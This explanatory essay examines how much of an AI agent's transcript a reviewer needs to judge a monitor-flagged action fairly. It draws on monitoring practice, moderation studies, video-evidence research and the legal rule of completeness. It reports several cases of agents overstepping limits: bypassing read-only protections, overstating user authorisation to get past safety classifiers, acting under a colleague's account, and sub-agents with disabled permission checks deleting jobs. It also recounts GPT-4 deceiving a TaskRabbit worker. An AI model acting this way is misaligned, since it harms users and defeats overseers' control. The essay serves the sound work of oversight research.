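# How much of an AI agent's transcript a human reviewer needs to judge a flagged action fairly

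## What a reviewer of a flagged agent action is shown and must decide

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to work through a task by itself, one action after another. The software running the model records its work in a transcript. Companies that use agents often run a second model, called a monitor, to check these transcripts for worrying conduct. When the monitor flags an action, a person has to decide whether the agent did anything wrong. That reviewer rarely reads the whole transcript. Another person or a program has already selected the part they will see, called the review window. Where the window starts and ends can affect the verdict as much as what the agent did.

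### What a transcript holds

The instructions in a transcript include the operator's standing rules, project files that the model reads at the start, and the user's requests, which can arrive at any point in the run. Stated reasoning is the text in which the model works out what to do next. Tool calls are the commands it issues, and tool results are what the computer returns. Messages are what the agent writes to the user, including the self-report, a closing message about its own work. A step is one output of the agent together with the tool result it produced.

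These parts are not equally trustworthy. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) separates the plan and the self-report, which the model writes, from the log of tool calls, which the surrounding software records as they occur. The log is stronger evidence, though it does not include the agent's reasons. Stated reasoning can supply them, but only 11.5% of the coding sessions analysed in the paper, from a public collection called SWE-chat, had any separate reasoning passages, and half of those passages were no longer than 40 characters.

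Some evidence never enters the transcript. The transcript shows the state of a disk before a command only if the agent listed it. When an agent hands work to sub-agents (further agents that it starts), their steps may be recorded in separate files.

Transcripts vary enormously in length. The median session in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sample had 59 actions, which a patient reviewer could read in full. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) analysed one evaluation of an agent doing machine-learning research that generated almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading them all would take about 650 hours.

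### Flags, and the people who read them

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a summary from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes how leading AI companies monitor the agents they use internally. Monitor models flag suspicious activity, and human reviewers then judge whether it is concerning and decide how to respond. The monitoring is offline, meaning that the action is over before anyone looks at it, so reviewers must also establish what the agent did.

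Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave figures for its own monitoring process in an August 2026 risk report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The monitors look for severe violations of what the user wanted, deception of the user and attempts to make an agent harder to observe, among other things. A second stage filters out common false alarms, and researchers then read about 50 runs a week by hand. According to thezvi, the filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine alarms.

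A flag therefore means only that a case needs attention. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in agents, defines its review flag as a record that a case needs human assessment. Flags can far outnumber findings. When Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs that agents had reached the internet, a first scan for things like web addresses flagged 9.2 million of them. A second scan, by Claude, re-identified four incidents the company already knew about.

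The cases that reach a person also tend to be hard to judge, because the routing rules are designed to select such cases. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents on long tasks, sends a run to human review when model judges disagree or lack confidence, when automated checks establish the system's final state but not whether the agent's conduct was justified, or when the evidence fits more than one reading of the behaviour.

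The reviewer then opens a review packet. The *BLINDSPOT* template has fields for the user's objective, the relevant policy, and a range of disputed turns with the request, the agent's reply, the tool calls and their results. It also has fields for the state of the environment before and after, two model judges' labels, and the reason the judges disagreed. But a permission that the user granted two hundred steps earlier falls outside the range, so the reviewer won't see it unless whoever fills in the template copies it in.

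*EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, gives reviewers the failed check, the requirement behind it, the finished document and the source material. This material is better suited to judging the document's quality than the agent's conduct. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) gave their human checker the transcript as the agent had seen it, but withheld the judge model's verdict and the name of the model under test so that neither could bias the checker's answer.

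### Four questions in one verdict

A reviewer who decides that an action "was fine" has answered several questions at once, and the answers can come apart.

A reviewer determines what happened from the tool calls and, above all, their results. A delete command can fail, and a restore can fail even when the agent tells the user it succeeded.

The reviewer must read more of the transcript to decide whether the action was within the mandate, meaning what the agent was asked and permitted to do. Lim and Neo, who study agents that overstep while trying to help, define an effective mandate as the range of actions a reasonable user would believe they had authorised. They build it from the literal request, any explicit limits, permissive remarks such as "do whatever it takes", and approvals given earlier in the session. If the user approves an expansion midway, the mandate changes from that point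 on. For each doubtful action, they ask whether the task strictly required it, whether it would surprise a reasonable user, and whether it crossed a stated limit, which they treat as the worst case. The sentences that establish the mandate may therefore be far from the flagged action.

The reviewer also cannot rely on the agent's own account of what the user authorised. Anthropic found its model Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up under 0.01% of monitored outputs. Still, overstepping is not clearly declining as models improve. In coding tests, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 tended more than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended.

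A reviewer must also consider what the agent could have known. In one of Lim and Neo's experiments, agents tried to edit a file that turned out to be read-only, and they got around the protection in 87 to 94 runs out of 100, depending on the model. A read-only error might just be a broken setting, and repairing broken settings is ordinary work for a coding agent. So Lim and Neo repeated the runs with a line in the project's instructions forbidding edits to read-only files. Two of the three models stopped bypassing the protection entirely, but the third, Kimi K3, still did so in 13 runs. The unlocking command can be identical with or without the rule, so a reviewer who saw only the command could not tell whether the agent was repairing a setting or breaking a rule.

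For a language model, "could have known" means, fairly concretely, that the information was in the text the model could read when it acted. That text may contain less than the transcript, because in long runs the software condenses older material into a summary to make room. It did so eight times in the run that Pilditch and colleagues analysed. A reviewer who scrolls back may therefore find a warning that the model could no longer read when it acted.

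Finally, the reviewer must judge harm separately from whether the agent exceeded its mandate. Lim and Neo score the two on different ten-point scales, consequence and deviation. Deviation measures how far the agent went past its mandate and how openly it did so. Consequence measures the effects of the unauthorised actions: how reversible they were, how important the affected systems were, and whether anything spread beyond the workspace. If the agent fully undoes its action, the consequence score falls by one point, but the deviation score stays the same. Telling the user about the action can lower only the deviation score, and a good result changes neither score.

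In one of their runs, an agent's access token stopped working, so it switched to a colleague's account, opened the code submission that the simulated user had asked for, and switched back. Little was damaged, but the agent had acted under another person's name without permission. By contrast, The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6, running without protective restrictions, had in a handful of cases wiped a user's entire home directory while trying to change a setting for temporary files. The loss was severe, but OpenAI called it "an honest mistake", and on its account the model never set out to exceed its instructions.

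The two scales do not cover everything a reviewer must decide. Lim and Neo tell their judge to score the unauthorised act and ignore intent, so the reviewer must assess separately what the agent could have known. By convention, an action within the mandate also gets the lowest consequence score, even if the user's instruction led to a disaster.

### False blame, false clearance and "can't tell"

A verdict is unfair if the full record would not support it. The reviewer may wrongly find misconduct (false blame) or wrongly find the conduct acceptable (false clearance). A good rule for choosing the review window keeps both errors rare. Tracking only false clearance would not be enough, because a reviewer who condemned every deletion would never clear a bad one but would blame agents for legitimate ones. False blame can lead a developer to restrict an agent that was doing its job, while false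 clearance leaves a fault in a model that may be running in thousands of other sessions.

Both definitions compare the verdict with the full record, which is not quite the same as the truth. They also assume a fixed standard. Lim and Neo's checker disagreed with a judge model in three cases out of ten, and more transcript would not have helped because the disagreement was over the standard. The checker had allowed edits to comments and notes, although the written rule covered edits to any file.

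Besides blaming or clearing the agent, a reviewer must be able to answer that the record is not enough to judge. *AgentDecept* labels a case "uncertain" when fewer than two of its three automated votes agree on an answer. *EvoCowork* lets human reviewers answer that the evidence does not settle the question. Lim and Neo's checker answered "can't tell" for two of 30 transcripts, and Lim and Neo left both out of their agreement figures instead of counting them as innocent. They distinguished "can't tell" from a "tough call", where the evidence is complete but the action is borderline.

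"Not enough to judge" can mean that the missing passage is outside the review window and needs to be fetched, or that nobody recorded it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, describes a case of the second kind at Anthropic. An employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but cannot confirm this because there is no monitoring record.

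### An invented example: the deleted folder

In an invented case that later sections also use, a user asks an agent to free disk space, and the run takes 340 steps. At step 9, the user permits the agent to delete old backups in a staging folder, a holding area for files. At step 57, the user tells it to leave finance files alone. At step 188, a directory listing shows finance backups inside the staging folder. At step 212, the agent deletes the folder, and a monitor flags the action. At step 230, the agent notices the error, restores the files and reports what happened.

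Suppose that a reviewer starts from the flagged step and receives the rest one piece at a time.

| The reviewer now also reads | What it adds | A careful verdict at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Step 212 | The agent deleted a whole folder | Not enough to judge, though a hurried reviewer might call it wrongdoing |
| The opening request | The user wanted disk space | Still not enough, but the deletion has an innocent purpose |
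| Step 9 | The user permitted deleting old backups there | Acceptable, if the folder held only old backups |
| Step 57 | Finance files were off limits | Acceptable, with the same condition |
| Step 188 | The folder held finance backups, and the listing showed them | Wrongdoing: the agent crossed a stated limit |
| Step 230 | The agent restored the files and reported the error | The breach stands, probably as an oversight, with little lasting harm |

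The verdict goes from undecided to acceptable, then to wrongdoing, then to a milder form of wrongdoing. At most of those stopping points, the case would have seemed complete to the reviewer. The ban on touching finance files at step 57 hardly matters until the reviewer reads step 188, since the ban is irrelevant to a folder that has no finance files.

The reviewer's mistake depends on which steps are missing. Without step 188, the reviewer wrongly clears the agent. Without step 9, the agent appears to have deleted a folder that nobody had offered it, including finance files, and the reviewer blames it for more than the record supports. With only steps 212 and 230, the reviewer reads an admission of error without knowing what the user had allowed or forbidden.

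According to the full record, the agent had permission to delete some of the files and was clearly prohibited from deleting the rest. The listing had appeared 24 steps before the deletion, so the model could read it unless the software had compacted it away. The later correction suggests that the agent made a careless mistake, though it hardly proves it. The finance backups were missing for 18 steps, and the reviewer should confirm from the tool results that the restore worked. If it did, the harm was small. A reviewer who clears the agent because the files were restored has considered the harm but not whether the agent was allowed to delete them. The reviewer needs only half a dozen passages to decide the case, but can't know that the other 330-odd steps add nothing without reading them.

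## How missing context changes the verdict

In the deleted-folder case, a single missing passage could change the verdict. Researchers have measured similar effects in online moderation, ratings of chatbot replies and judgements of video evidence. Some found that people without context were too harsh, while others found them too lenient. This seems to depend largely on what the missing passage would have told them.

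### What an excerpt can leave out

An agent looks worse when the reviewer can't see that it had permission. Deleting a colleague's files, for example, looks like sabotage without the colleague's message asking for it. Leaving out a limit has the opposite effect, because a forbidden action then looks like ordinary work. Limits that the user states late are especially easy to leave out, since whoever prepares the material for review may copy the opening request and assume it covers the whole run.

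The flagged step may also refer to something outside the excerpt. Suppose an agent writes "going with the second option, as agreed" and runs a script it wrote a hundred steps earlier. The reviewer needs to see the list of options, the user's agreement and the script, but may not notice that they are missing because the agent's sentence reads smoothly without them.

An excerpt that stops at the flagged step also leaves out any later correction, such as the restored files in the folder case. The reviewer may then overestimate the harm or take a careless mistake for a deliberate act.

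A monitor flags a step because it looks suspicious, so an excerpt built around that step is a biased sample of the transcript. Any innocent explanation probably lies in steps that looked too ordinary to flag, and the feature that triggered the flag can also sway the reviewer. *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli, 2021) measured a similar effect with swearing on Twitter. When people judged a tweet alone, the correlation between swear words and the verdict "abusive" was 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match. When they also read the earlier tweets in the conversation, it fell to 0.39. Reviewers who saw only the flagged tweet would often have agreed with a monitor that flagged swearing, but their agreement would have been weak evidence that the monitor was right.

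### Posts that look worse, or better, on their own

Menini and colleagues studied 8,018 tweets, each with at least one earlier tweet in its thread. Three online crowd workers judged each tweet with the conversation above it. About three months later, workers from the same pool judged the same tweets alone. Workers called 18% of the tweets abusive without context and 10% with it. In one tweet, a user swears and says they are hanging up. Read alone, it seems like the angry end of a phone call, but the previous tweet shows that the user is joking about a call someone else is about to make.

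In threads with six or more earlier tweets, workers who saw no context called 14% of tweets abusive, while workers who saw the context called 6% of the same tweets abusive. In threads with just one earlier tweet, the figures were 20% and 12%. The longer threads were milder to begin with, but context still reduced "abusive" verdicts by a larger share there, more than half compared with about two-fifths in the short threads.

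An earlier experiment pointed the other way. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) asked workers whether each of 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages was toxic, meaning rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. One group saw only the comment, and another also saw the previous comment and the thread title. With context, the verdict changed for 13 comments, nine to toxic and four to non-toxic. For example, "Great argument!" looks like praise to a reader who hasn't seen the insulting comment it answers.

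In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with 10,000 posts from another site, scoring each post by the share of workers who found it toxic. Showing the previous post lowered the score for 24.3% of posts and raised it for 9.6%. The paper describes this as consistent with the Wikipedia result, although that experiment found the reverse. Most shifts were small, and the yes-or-no verdict stayed the same for 94.7% of posts.

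In both the Wikipedia and Twitter experiments, a post that looked bad alone was much more likely to get a different verdict in context than one that looked harmless. Only 11 of the 250 Wikipedia comments seemed toxic without context, so few verdicts could become milder. With context, four of those 11, more than a third, no longer seemed toxic, while nine of the other 239, about 4%, now did. On Twitter, nearly 60% of the tweets that had looked abusive no longer did in context, and about 3% of the rest came to look abusive. Flagged actions also look bad alone, which suggests that reviewers without context are more at risk of wrongly blaming the agent than of wrongly clearing it.

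Some of those reversals would have happened without any added context. People label inconsistently, and a second round of labelling tends to overturn a larger share of the rarer verdict. In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021) examined the 1,070 Twitter verdicts that had changed. One of the three sorted the changes by cause and judged that the context had been necessary in 55% of cases. In 21%, the verdict without context was a mistake, and in 14% the tweet was unclear either way. In the remaining 10%, the context may have misled the workers. For example, they had passed a tweet calling a politician a "disgusting excuse for a human" when it appeared among similar complaints. These figures rest on one person's judgement, but they are a reason not to treat every changed verdict as a correction.

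People may also ignore the context they are given. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed workers more of the preceding thread, the workers tended to ignore all of it. The researchers went back to showing a single earlier comment and asked workers to compare its toxicity with that of the comment they were judging, so that the workers had to read both.

Reviewers can sometimes tell that context is missing. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), people judging short speech samples could not tell whether one insult was a joke, or whom or what a Spanish speaker was calling a monster. They agreed unanimously on toxicity in only 66% of samples at first, then reached consensus on all but one after discussion. But people who all lack the same passage can discuss their way to agreement without learning anything about what it contained.

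### Replies that look better on their own

In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) varied the amount of context, much as one might vary a review window. They took 40 conversations in which one person asked for a film and another, standing in for a recommendation system, suggested one. The conversations typically had ten or eleven messages of about 14 words each. Across two phases, 78 crowd workers judged the same replies after seeing different material, with three workers judging each reply in each condition.

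The workers judged whether the suggested film fitted the request (relevance) and rated the reply's usefulness on a three-point scale. When rating usefulness, they also saw the user's next message, which often showed how the user had taken the suggestion. Siro and colleagues measured agreement among the workers with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

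| What workers saw besides the current exchange | Agreement on relevance | Agreement on usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three earlier messages | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Seven earlier messages, treated as the full context | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's first request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A summary by the language model GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4's statement of what the user wanted | 0.51 | 0.53 |

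Workers agreed more about relevance as they saw more context, probably because users said early on what kind of film they liked. Their agreement about usefulness rose at first and then fell. The full conversation sometimes conflicted with the user's next message. For example, the system recommended a film the user had already seen, and the user then said they would watch it. Some workers gave more weight to the history and others to the reaction. The extra messages revealed a real conflict in the evidence, so the lower agreement does not show that the workers judged worse.

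Workers without context rated more replies relevant and useful than workers with the full context did, and Siro and colleagues suggest this was because they had no evidence for marking a reply down. Only 61% of their relevance ratings matched those of workers with the full context, and only 15% of their usefulness ratings did. Random answers would match a third of the time if all three usefulness ratings were equally common, so the ratings had probably shifted systematically. Yet the workers without context agreed with one another on usefulness more than the workers with full context did. Reviewers who see too little of an agent's transcript could likewise agree with one another and still be far from the verdict that the full record supports.

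In the second phase, workers who could not see the earlier conversation got a short substitute for it. The user's first request, found by a program that searched for phrases such as "looking for", produced the highest agreement of all. The GPT-4 summary helped with relevance but not with usefulness. Siro and colleagues had to regenerate 15 summaries that left out too many of the films, and workers complained that the summaries did not convey the user's feelings. The paper reports that annotation took less time with these substitutes than with the full conversation, but it doesn't give the times.

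The first request may not help reviewers as much when they judge agents. Users in these conversations usually kept the same preference throughout, whereas the user in the deleted-folder case added a limit at step 57. Siro and colleagues also had no ratings from the original users, so they could measure whether workers agreed with each other but not whether their ratings were right.

A test of machine judges shows an even stronger tendency to approve. For *AGENTHORIZON*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) had people record themselves doing pairs of closely related computer tasks, with a median length of 121 steps. Swapping the instructions within a pair produces a run that looks competent but does not follow its instruction. In one example, the instruction calls for a triangle in a logo, but the recording shows someone drawing a pentagon, then colouring and exporting it as requested.

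Lù and colleagues then withheld the instruction from one judge, the model Qwen 3.6 27B, but still gave it every screenshot and action. It accepted about 99% of the runs as successful, including 246 of the 251 that matched their instruction and all 273 that didn't. No judge could have separated the two groups, because success depends on what was requested. The model could have rejected the runs, but it nearly always treated a smooth run as a successful one. The answer form asked for a yes or a no and a level of confidence, with no option for "can't tell".

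The model was lenient when it lacked the instruction, but it was mostly harsh when it had the instruction and only the final screenshot, accepting just 41% of matching runs and 43% of mismatched ones. In both cases it did no better than a coin toss. With the instruction and the full run, the same model averaged 77.6% accuracy across matching and mismatched runs on the harder tasks and 96% on the easier ones.

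A judge that has the instruction may still fail to apply it. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 saw both the instruction and the run, and accepted the run even though it posted an unrequested update to a company's all-staff channel. Lù and colleagues built their mismatches to be near misses, and they warn against treating the instruction-free results as a model of agent failures in general.

### Slow motion and camera angle

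Video studies have tested a judgment closer to blame, which is whether the person meant to do it. Slow motion, like an excerpt, makes one moment fill more of the viewer's attention, though it removes nothing from the recording. In *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent*, Caruso, Burns and Converse (2016) showed 1,610 people either surveillance footage from a murder or footage of violent contact in professional American football. Viewers who watched in slow motion saw the act as more intentional. According to Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict*, they felt that the actor had more time to act, even when they knew how much time had really passed.

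In four further experiments with 2,737 people, watching the clip at both speeds reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, according to the part of the abstract reproduced in Bownds (2016), *Slow motion increases perceived intent*. WTTW's *Actions Seen as More Intentional in Slow Motion, Study Finds* recounts that prosecutors in a homicide case had argued that jurors who saw both versions could not be biased, and this result counts against that argument.

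Experienced judges may be less susceptible, though the evidence is mixed. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* found that football referees tended to choose more severe penalties after watching slow-motion clips. But *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, a study of elite officials, found no significant difference in how intentional they thought the actions were. The second study's conclusions apply only to people with that training, and we don't yet know whether professional agent reviewers also become less susceptible.

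Camera angle can also affect how people judge a recording. In an early experiment, 24 students each watched one of three recordings of the same mock interrogation, in which a suspect confessed to shoplifting. Students thought the police officer had used little coercion when the camera showed mainly the suspect, more when it showed both people equally, and the most when it showed mainly the officer. The experiment was small, with eight students per recording, but later ones also found that focusing on the suspect made confessions seem more voluntary and suspects more guilty.

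The same mechanism can make viewers lenient. *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent* compared police body-camera footage with dashboard-camera footage of the same incidents. Viewers of the body-camera footage judged the officer's actions less intentional, partly because a body camera hardly shows its wearer and people seem to assign more intent to whoever is prominent in the frame.

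An excerpt that contains only an agent's reasoning and commands focuses the reviewer on the agent and leaves out the user's pressure and the computer's error messages. By analogy with the interrogation experiment, the reviewer might blame the agent too much. The effect may be weaker in text, though, since people in that experiment who read a transcript judged the confession much as those who had watched the officer did.

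### Leniency or blame?

When context is missing, people and models in these studies seem to judge by how the visible part looks, which does not produce one general bias. They accept a plausible film recommendation when they can't see the user's tastes, and reject a friendly tweet full of swearing when they can't see that the people involved are friends.

On that reading, whether a reviewer wrongly blames or wrongly clears a flagged action depends on how bad the action looks by itself. A command that wipes a folder or unlocks a protected file looks alarming, so a reviewer who hasn't seen the permission for it will lean towards blame. An email to a customer looks routine, so a reviewer who hasn't seen the earlier instruction to contact nobody will probably clear it, even though it was flagged. Since monitors select for alarming steps, false blame may be the more common error overall. False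 clearance would then occur mostly when the agent violated a limit that the user stated elsewhere.

This is an inference, because none of these experiments showed people the same flagged agent action with different amounts of the transcript and counted how often the verdict changed. Participants judged short posts, brief conversations or video clips, not hundreds of steps of technical work. The moderation workers also did not know that anyone had already marked a post as suspicious, whereas a reviewer knows that a monitor raised a flag, and that knowledge may bias the verdict. The percentages from these studies are therefore poor estimates of how often reviewers misjudge agents' actions.

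### Two disputes over excerpts

Researchers already disagree about missing context in studies of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) argues that this research relies too much on striking anecdotes. It discusses a well-known one from OpenAI's published account of its GPT-4 tests. The model tried to hire a worker on the odd-jobs marketplace TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, and posed as a blind person.

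People who retell the TaskRabbit story often omit that a researcher suggested using the site and did the browsing because the model couldn't. These facts show that the model didn't come up with the plan alone, but they don't explain away its lie. A hint from the researcher might explain the lie, but outsiders can't check for one because the prompts and transcript are not public.

Summerfield and colleagues compare this work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers noted down the most impressive signs and took them as evidence of language. The psychologist Herb Terrace instead recorded every interaction with a chimpanzee called Nim and reviewed the videos. He found that Nim really had made the right signs, but that the trainers had unconsciously prompted him with cues that the excerpts left out.

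Summerfield and colleagues also object that one transcript cannot show how often something happens. If a tennis player wrongly calls a ball out, we can't tell from that point alone whether they cheated or made a mistake. Summerfield and colleagues therefore want researchers to report how often a behaviour occurred and in what circumstances. Someone worried about worst cases can reply that one example shows a behaviour is possible, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes are useful for highlighting such risks. For someone reviewing a single flagged action, frequency matters less, because the question is what this agent did in this run, but the circumstances matter just as much.

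The other dispute is a lawsuit, *Raine v. OpenAI*, in which the family of a teenager who died is suing the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. In a statement published on 25 November 2025 and reported by LexisNexis, OpenAI objected that the complaint included "selective portions of his chats that require more context". It gave the court the full transcripts under seal. According to The Decoder, the company's lawyers say that the model directed the teenager to sources of support more than 100 times and that he disguised his intentions to get past its warnings. The family disputes that account and accuses OpenAI of releasing the model despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users.

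OpenAI's count is also selective, because it does not show what the model wrote between those referrals. The transcripts are sealed, so the public cannot check either side's choice of passages. There appears to be no ruling in the case yet. OpenAI has said that a court combined a number of mental-health cases about ChatGPT into one California proceeding, and Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated lawsuits against the company on 1 December 2026. Handing over every conversation is one way to correct a selective excerpt, but it exposes a great deal of private material. Evidence law also has a narrower remedy that lets a party add only the passages needed to make the excerpt fair.

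## The legal right to complete a misleading excerpt

Lawyers call this remedy the rule of completeness, and US federal courts apply it through Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. When one side in a trial presents part of something a person said or wrote outside the courtroom, the other side can require that the jury also see or hear whatever else it needs to understand that part fairly.

The usual example of a misleading excerpt is half a confession. A murder suspect tells the police that the gun was his but that he sold it months before the killing. If the prosecutor presents only the first half, the jury will wrongly think he admitted owning the gun at the time of the murder. The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules used this example in its note on the 2023 version of Rule 106, reprinted in *Evidence* (Capra, Saltzburg and Arguello, 2023).

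### How the rule works

The rule applies only when the quoted part of a statement gives a false impression of the whole and the passage the other side wants to add corrects that impression.

A passage that merely contradicts the quoted part doesn't qualify. The committee's example is a defendant who first denies guilt and later admits it. The prosecutor may present the admission alone, because the earlier denial doesn't change what the admission meant. *Evidentiary Irony and the Incomplete Rule of Completeness* (Capra and Richter, 2020) cites a 2019 appeal with the same result, in which a man had denied owning a firearm before he confessed to it. By contrast, "I had sold it" would qualify because it changes the meaning of "the gun was mine".

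Rule 106 lets the other side add the rest of the statement, or separate statements, that "in fairness ought to be considered at the same time". The addition can therefore come from a different document or conversation. Since 2023 it can also be an unrecorded remark, though whoever offers it must prove that someone said it.

Each side in an American trial normally presents its evidence in turn, so a defendant might wait days to correct the prosecutor's excerpt. Rule 106 allows the defence to interrupt. According to Capra and Richter, the original drafters worried about "the inadequacy of repair work" later in the trial. The Legal Intelligencer's *Use Rule 106 to Your Advantage*, an article for trial lawyers, gives a similar reason, that people find it hard to give up a view once they have formed it. Judges may still allow a correction later if they think that works better.

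The hardest part of the rule concerns hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude hearsay, but they let a party use an opponent's own words against them. A prosecutor can therefore present a suspect's "the gun was mine", but the suspect can't use this exemption to present his own "I had sold it". Before 2023, some federal courts let prosecutors quote part of a confession and block the rest as hearsay.

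The drafting committee voted unanimously in 2021 to propose ending this. It reasoned that a party who misleads the jury with a selective excerpt forfeits the right to object to the correction (report reproduced in the Colorado Supreme Court Advisory Committee on the Rules of Evidence's *Agenda*, 2025). The amended rule therefore allows completion "over a hearsay objection".

What the added words can prove depends on why the jury needs them. Sometimes the jury needs to know only what a person had heard before acting, whether or not it was true. The suspect's remark about selling the gun is different, because it corrects the false impression only if he really had sold it. So the jury may treat the remark as evidence of the sale, but doesn't have to believe it.

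In *People v. McLaughlin*, a Colorado drink-driving case, prosecutors had edited a police video to remove the defendant's claims that an unidentified woman had been driving. Criminal Legal News' *Colorado Supreme Court Announces Self Serving Hearsay Statements Introduced Under Rule Completeness* reports that the court held fairness required including those claims, even though police had seen him getting out of the driver's door. A jury could still reject his explanation after hearing it.

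### From The Queen's Case to Rule 106

Courts have applied some form of the rule since at least the seventeenth century, but the modern argument about its scope began with *The Queen's Case* in 1820. The House of Lords was hearing proceedings against the Queen and asked senior judges how ordinary courts handled evidence. The judges answered that a lawyer could not tell a witness what a letter contained without producing it, because the whole letter might have a very different effect from a part.

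The judges were more generous about conversations. Once a lawyer had proved part of what the opposing party said, that party could introduce everything else they had said about the subject of the lawsuit in the same conversation, even if it did not explain the quoted part. Lord Denman rejected this rule in *Prince v. Samo* (1838) and allowed only what would explain or qualify the part already in evidence.

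In *Rouse v. Whited* (1862), the New York Court of Appeals illustrated the difference with the example of a man sued over two promissory notes, or written promises to pay. He says the first is a forgery and that he has already paid the second. The plaintiff proves that the man once admitted signing the first. Under *The Queen's Case*, the man may show that in the same conversation he also claimed to have paid the second. Under *Prince v. Samo* he may not, because paying one note has nothing to do with signing the other.

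The New York court preferred the narrower rule, then applied it to less clear facts. A sheriff had seized and sold some property to pay a debt. The defendants had said that the property belonged to the plaintiff, and that the debt was his too. The court thought the second remark plainly qualified the first, since a man whose property is sold to pay his own debt has nothing to sue over. A Missouri court applied the same test to the same remarks in 1890, but could not see how a statement about the debt explained a statement about the property (Bouck, 2025, *Two Rules of Completeness*).

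John Henry Wigmore, who wrote a leading American treatise on evidence, also favoured the narrow rule. He thought the "whole" of a statement meant a whole thought, which might take one sentence or many pages, and he conceded that this made any fixed test difficult. He excluded acts from the rule, arguing that words easily change meaning when excerpted, but acts are rarely so closely connected that one misleads without the others.

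Rule 106 took effect in 1975. The Department of Justice had objected that "fairness" was too vague and asked for a rule limited to the same document and the same subject, but the drafters kept the word. The rule covered only written and recorded statements and did not mention hearsay.

The U.S. Supreme Court (1988) gave its fullest account of the rule of completeness in *Beech Aircraft Corp. v. Rainey*. Rainey blamed a loss of engine power for the Navy aircraft crash that killed his wife, and months later he explained this theory in a long letter to a Navy officer. At trial, the defence questioned him about only two points in the letter, both of which suggested pilot error: his wife had tried to cancel the flight, partly because her student was tired, and either she or the student had made an abrupt right turn. When Rainey's lawyer asked whether he had also written that a loss of power was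 the probable cause, the trial judge blocked the question.

The Supreme Court held that the jury had received a distorted impression of the letter. Jurors could have concluded that Rainey had thought of the engine theory only later, for the lawsuit. The Court based its decision on the ordinary rules of relevance rather than on Rule 106, reasoning that a passage needed to correct a distortion is relevant evidence. It also described Rule 106 as only a partial version of the older judge-made law, which left trial lawyers with two sets of rules to consult.

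The 2023 amendment was meant to replace both with a single rule. It added unrecorded statements and settled the hearsay question, but state courts have their own rules. Bouck counts at least two that have followed the federal approach to hearsay. Pennsylvania's version still covers only written or recorded statements and doesn't address hearsay, according to the comment in Pennsylvania Courts' *Rule 106. Remainder of or Related Writings or Recorded Statements* (2025).

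### Broad and narrow completion

The positions of 1820 and 1838 survive as a broad and a narrow standard. The broad standard admits whatever gives the quoted part a fair context, while the narrow one admits only what explains or clarifies that part.

US military courts use both standards. Their version of Rule 106 leaves the matter to the judge's sense of fairness, but a second rule lets the accused introduce the rest of any confession the prosecution has quoted in part. Georgia similarly gives a party the right to the whole of an admission and the conversation connected with it. Most American courts prefer the narrow standard. Capra and Richter find that federal courts apply it uniformly, and the committee endorsed it in its 2023 note. Bouck, who wants state courts to adopt the broad standard, replies that committee notes don't bind judges and that the two standards are hard to distinguish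 in practice.

The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided *United States v. Williston* in 2017. Investigators had filmed a roughly 90-minute interview with a young man about the killing of his partner's small child. At trial, prosecutors played about 24 minutes of it, in segments as short as seven seconds. The defence asked to add passages in which he said that child abuse was wrong and that he would not hit his own children. The judge offered to play the entire video, but the defence lawyer declined because other parts would have hurt his client. The jury saw only the prosecutors' selection, which was the only evidence the jurors asked to see again.

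The appeals court upheld the conviction. It asked whether each extra passage explained the evidence already shown, put it in context, avoided misleading the jury and helped the jury understand it fairly. Williston's remarks about child abuse might have made him seem less capable of the crime, but they did not clarify anything in the segments the jury had watched.

That reasoning is persuasive for those remarks, but less so for another part of the video that the jury never saw, in which Williston apparently cried. An FBI agent conceded under questioning that he had no reason to doubt this. In closing arguments, the prosecutor still pointed out how calm Williston looked on the video and told the jury that he had shown no grief. The appeals court noted that the prosecutor had raised the subject only after the defence did. But when someone uses an excerpt to show that a person had no reaction,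 omitting a reaction changes the excerpt's meaning, so the omitted part ought to qualify for inclusion even under the narrow standard.

So an excerpt that is fair for one purpose can be misleading for another. A reviewer has several questions to answer about an agent, and an excerpt that fairly shows what the agent did may still mislead the reviewer about what it knew.

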